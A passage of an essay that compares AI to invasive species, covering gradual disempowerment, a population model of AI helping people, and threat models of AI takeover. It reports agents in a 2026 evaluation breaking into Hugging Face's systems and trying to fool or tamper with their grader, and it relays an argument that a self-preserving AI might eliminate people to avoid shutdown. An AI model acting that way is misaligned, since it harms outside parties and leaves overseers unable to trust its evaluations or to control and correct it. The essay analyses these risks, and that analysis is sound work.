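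The dispute over PJM's auctions supports Jedlička a little, because people noticed a cost and organised against it. But they could do so because regulators still have to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which regulators no longer have to, so present resistance does not refute it. The best time to resist may be while AI still seems mostly useful, but fewer people see a reason to resist then.

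*Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. A company that gains from such a team has little reason to join the resistance to AI, even if agents might later replace its own staff.

### Mutual benefit and indifference

Unequal species often coexist, and some help each other. In 1863, Samuel Butler thought that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they merged to form the first complex cells.

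Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to test Butler's idea. Copies of an AI system share software and equipment, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people first repair the systems that have helped them, helping people works as insurance, and natural selection can favour it even though it takes resources the system could have used to copy itself.

The amount of help that evolves may still be too small. Let *f* be the share of AI activity that helps people, *b* the benefit to human population growth if all of it helped, *h* the harm if none did, and *g* the growth rate without AI. Once AI greatly outnumbers people, their growth rate approaches

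g + fb − (1 − f)h

The human population can keep growing only if *f* is greater than (h − g)/(b + h). If *g* is 1 per cent per generation, and *b* and *h* are both 5 per cent, AI must spend more than 40 per cent of its activity helping people. If selection favours AI that spends only 20 per cent of its activity this way, the human population shrinks by about 2 per cent per generation.

In the model, the outcome depends on whether AI needs people. If it cannot recover from failures without them, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so AI becomes scarcer and people do not go extinct. If it can repair itself and grow faster than people, too little help leads to human extinction. The first case resembles a predator with only one prey species, and the second resembles cats that can eat rabbits when other prey is scarce.

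In this model, *h* could stand for lost farmland or deliberate killing, because only the size of the harm matters. Continued dependence is therefore a better safeguard than AI competing rather than attacking. This result requires strong assumptions, including that AI's effect on people depends only on how much it helps and how common it is. It also requires people to check which systems deserve repair. Checking takes effort, so if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who leave it to others do better, and in the model people then stop checking.

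Bengio and colleagues think that a bargain with an AI bent on preserving itself would last only until the AI could take over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether a misaligned AI, one with goals people did not intend, would therefore disempower humanity. An AI could have odd or undesirable goals and still care enough about people to leave them in charge. It would be a threat of this kind only if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or cared so much about some other goal that the loss seemed worthwhile.

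Most introduced plants never become invasive, and many live beside natives without measurable harm. This is a fair criticism of arguments that treat every unintended AI goal as a threat. But an AI that was indifferent to people would still be dangerous if its goals required the land or energy they use, just as people cleared forests while indifferent to most of the insects living there.

### When competitors attack

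Competition and attack have separate definitions but can overlap in nature. Grey squirrels compete with red squirrels and also infect them with squirrelpox. Interference competition between animals, such as ants, often involves fighting.

Unlike native plants competing with a weed, people could switch off an AI that competed with them, which would give it more reason to fight. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might try to remove that threat by ending its dependence on people or, in the extreme case, by eliminating them. Competition would then lead to attack once people resisted. People might also strike first, especially if losing their livelihoods convinced them that they had little time left.

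AI agents have already attacked an outsider while working on something else. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the agents did was meant to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. These agents did not need an evolved drive to dominate in order to do harm, and Boudry may well be right that AI has no such drive.

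Intent still makes some difference. A predator with other food can keep killing until no prey are left, and an AI that set out to kill people could search for the survivors. An AI that only wanted electricity would have little reason to pursue a few thousand people who used almost none. So competition alone is probably less likely than a determined attack to kill everyone. Billions of people could still lose their livelihoods or their say in the future, and competition would not prevent a later attack.

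### An island species with eight billion members

By most measures, people are far less vulnerable than a threatened island species. There are about eight billion of them, they eat almost anything, and they live from deserts to the Arctic. A disaster that killed everyone on one continent would leave survivors elsewhere who could resettle it. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptability that let people thrive on every continent will also shape how they live with AI.

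However, a large range protects a species only from threats that cannot cover all of it. The burrowing bettong disappeared from its huge mainland range because cats and foxes spread just as widely, and it survived only on islands they never reached. Large numbers did not save the American chestnut from functional extinction either. A competitor that spanned the planet would leave people no refuge. They would be like a species confined to one small island, with no population elsewhere that could resettle it if they died out.

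The continents also offer less protection if they would fail together. In the earlier example, living in ten habitats protected a native species well against a competitor only because the outcome in each habitat was independent. Countries are not independent, because many use the same AI systems, buy chips from the same few suppliers and trade in the same markets for food and fuel. A country that refused to use AI might become a refuge, but it could also fall behind its rivals and come under pressure to adopt it.

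People are less naive than island birds because they can recognise a threat they have never met, pass laws against it and change their behaviour within months, without waiting for natural selection. But people who recognise a danger may still disagree about how to respond. They may also recognise it too late, as the keepers on Stephens Island did when they failed to save the wren from cats.

Unlike native animals such as wrens and bettongs, people are also introducing their own competitor. They can decide how many AI systems to build, what to let them control and whether to keep them dependent on human repair. But different companies and governments make those decisions, and each stands to gain by moving ahead of the others.
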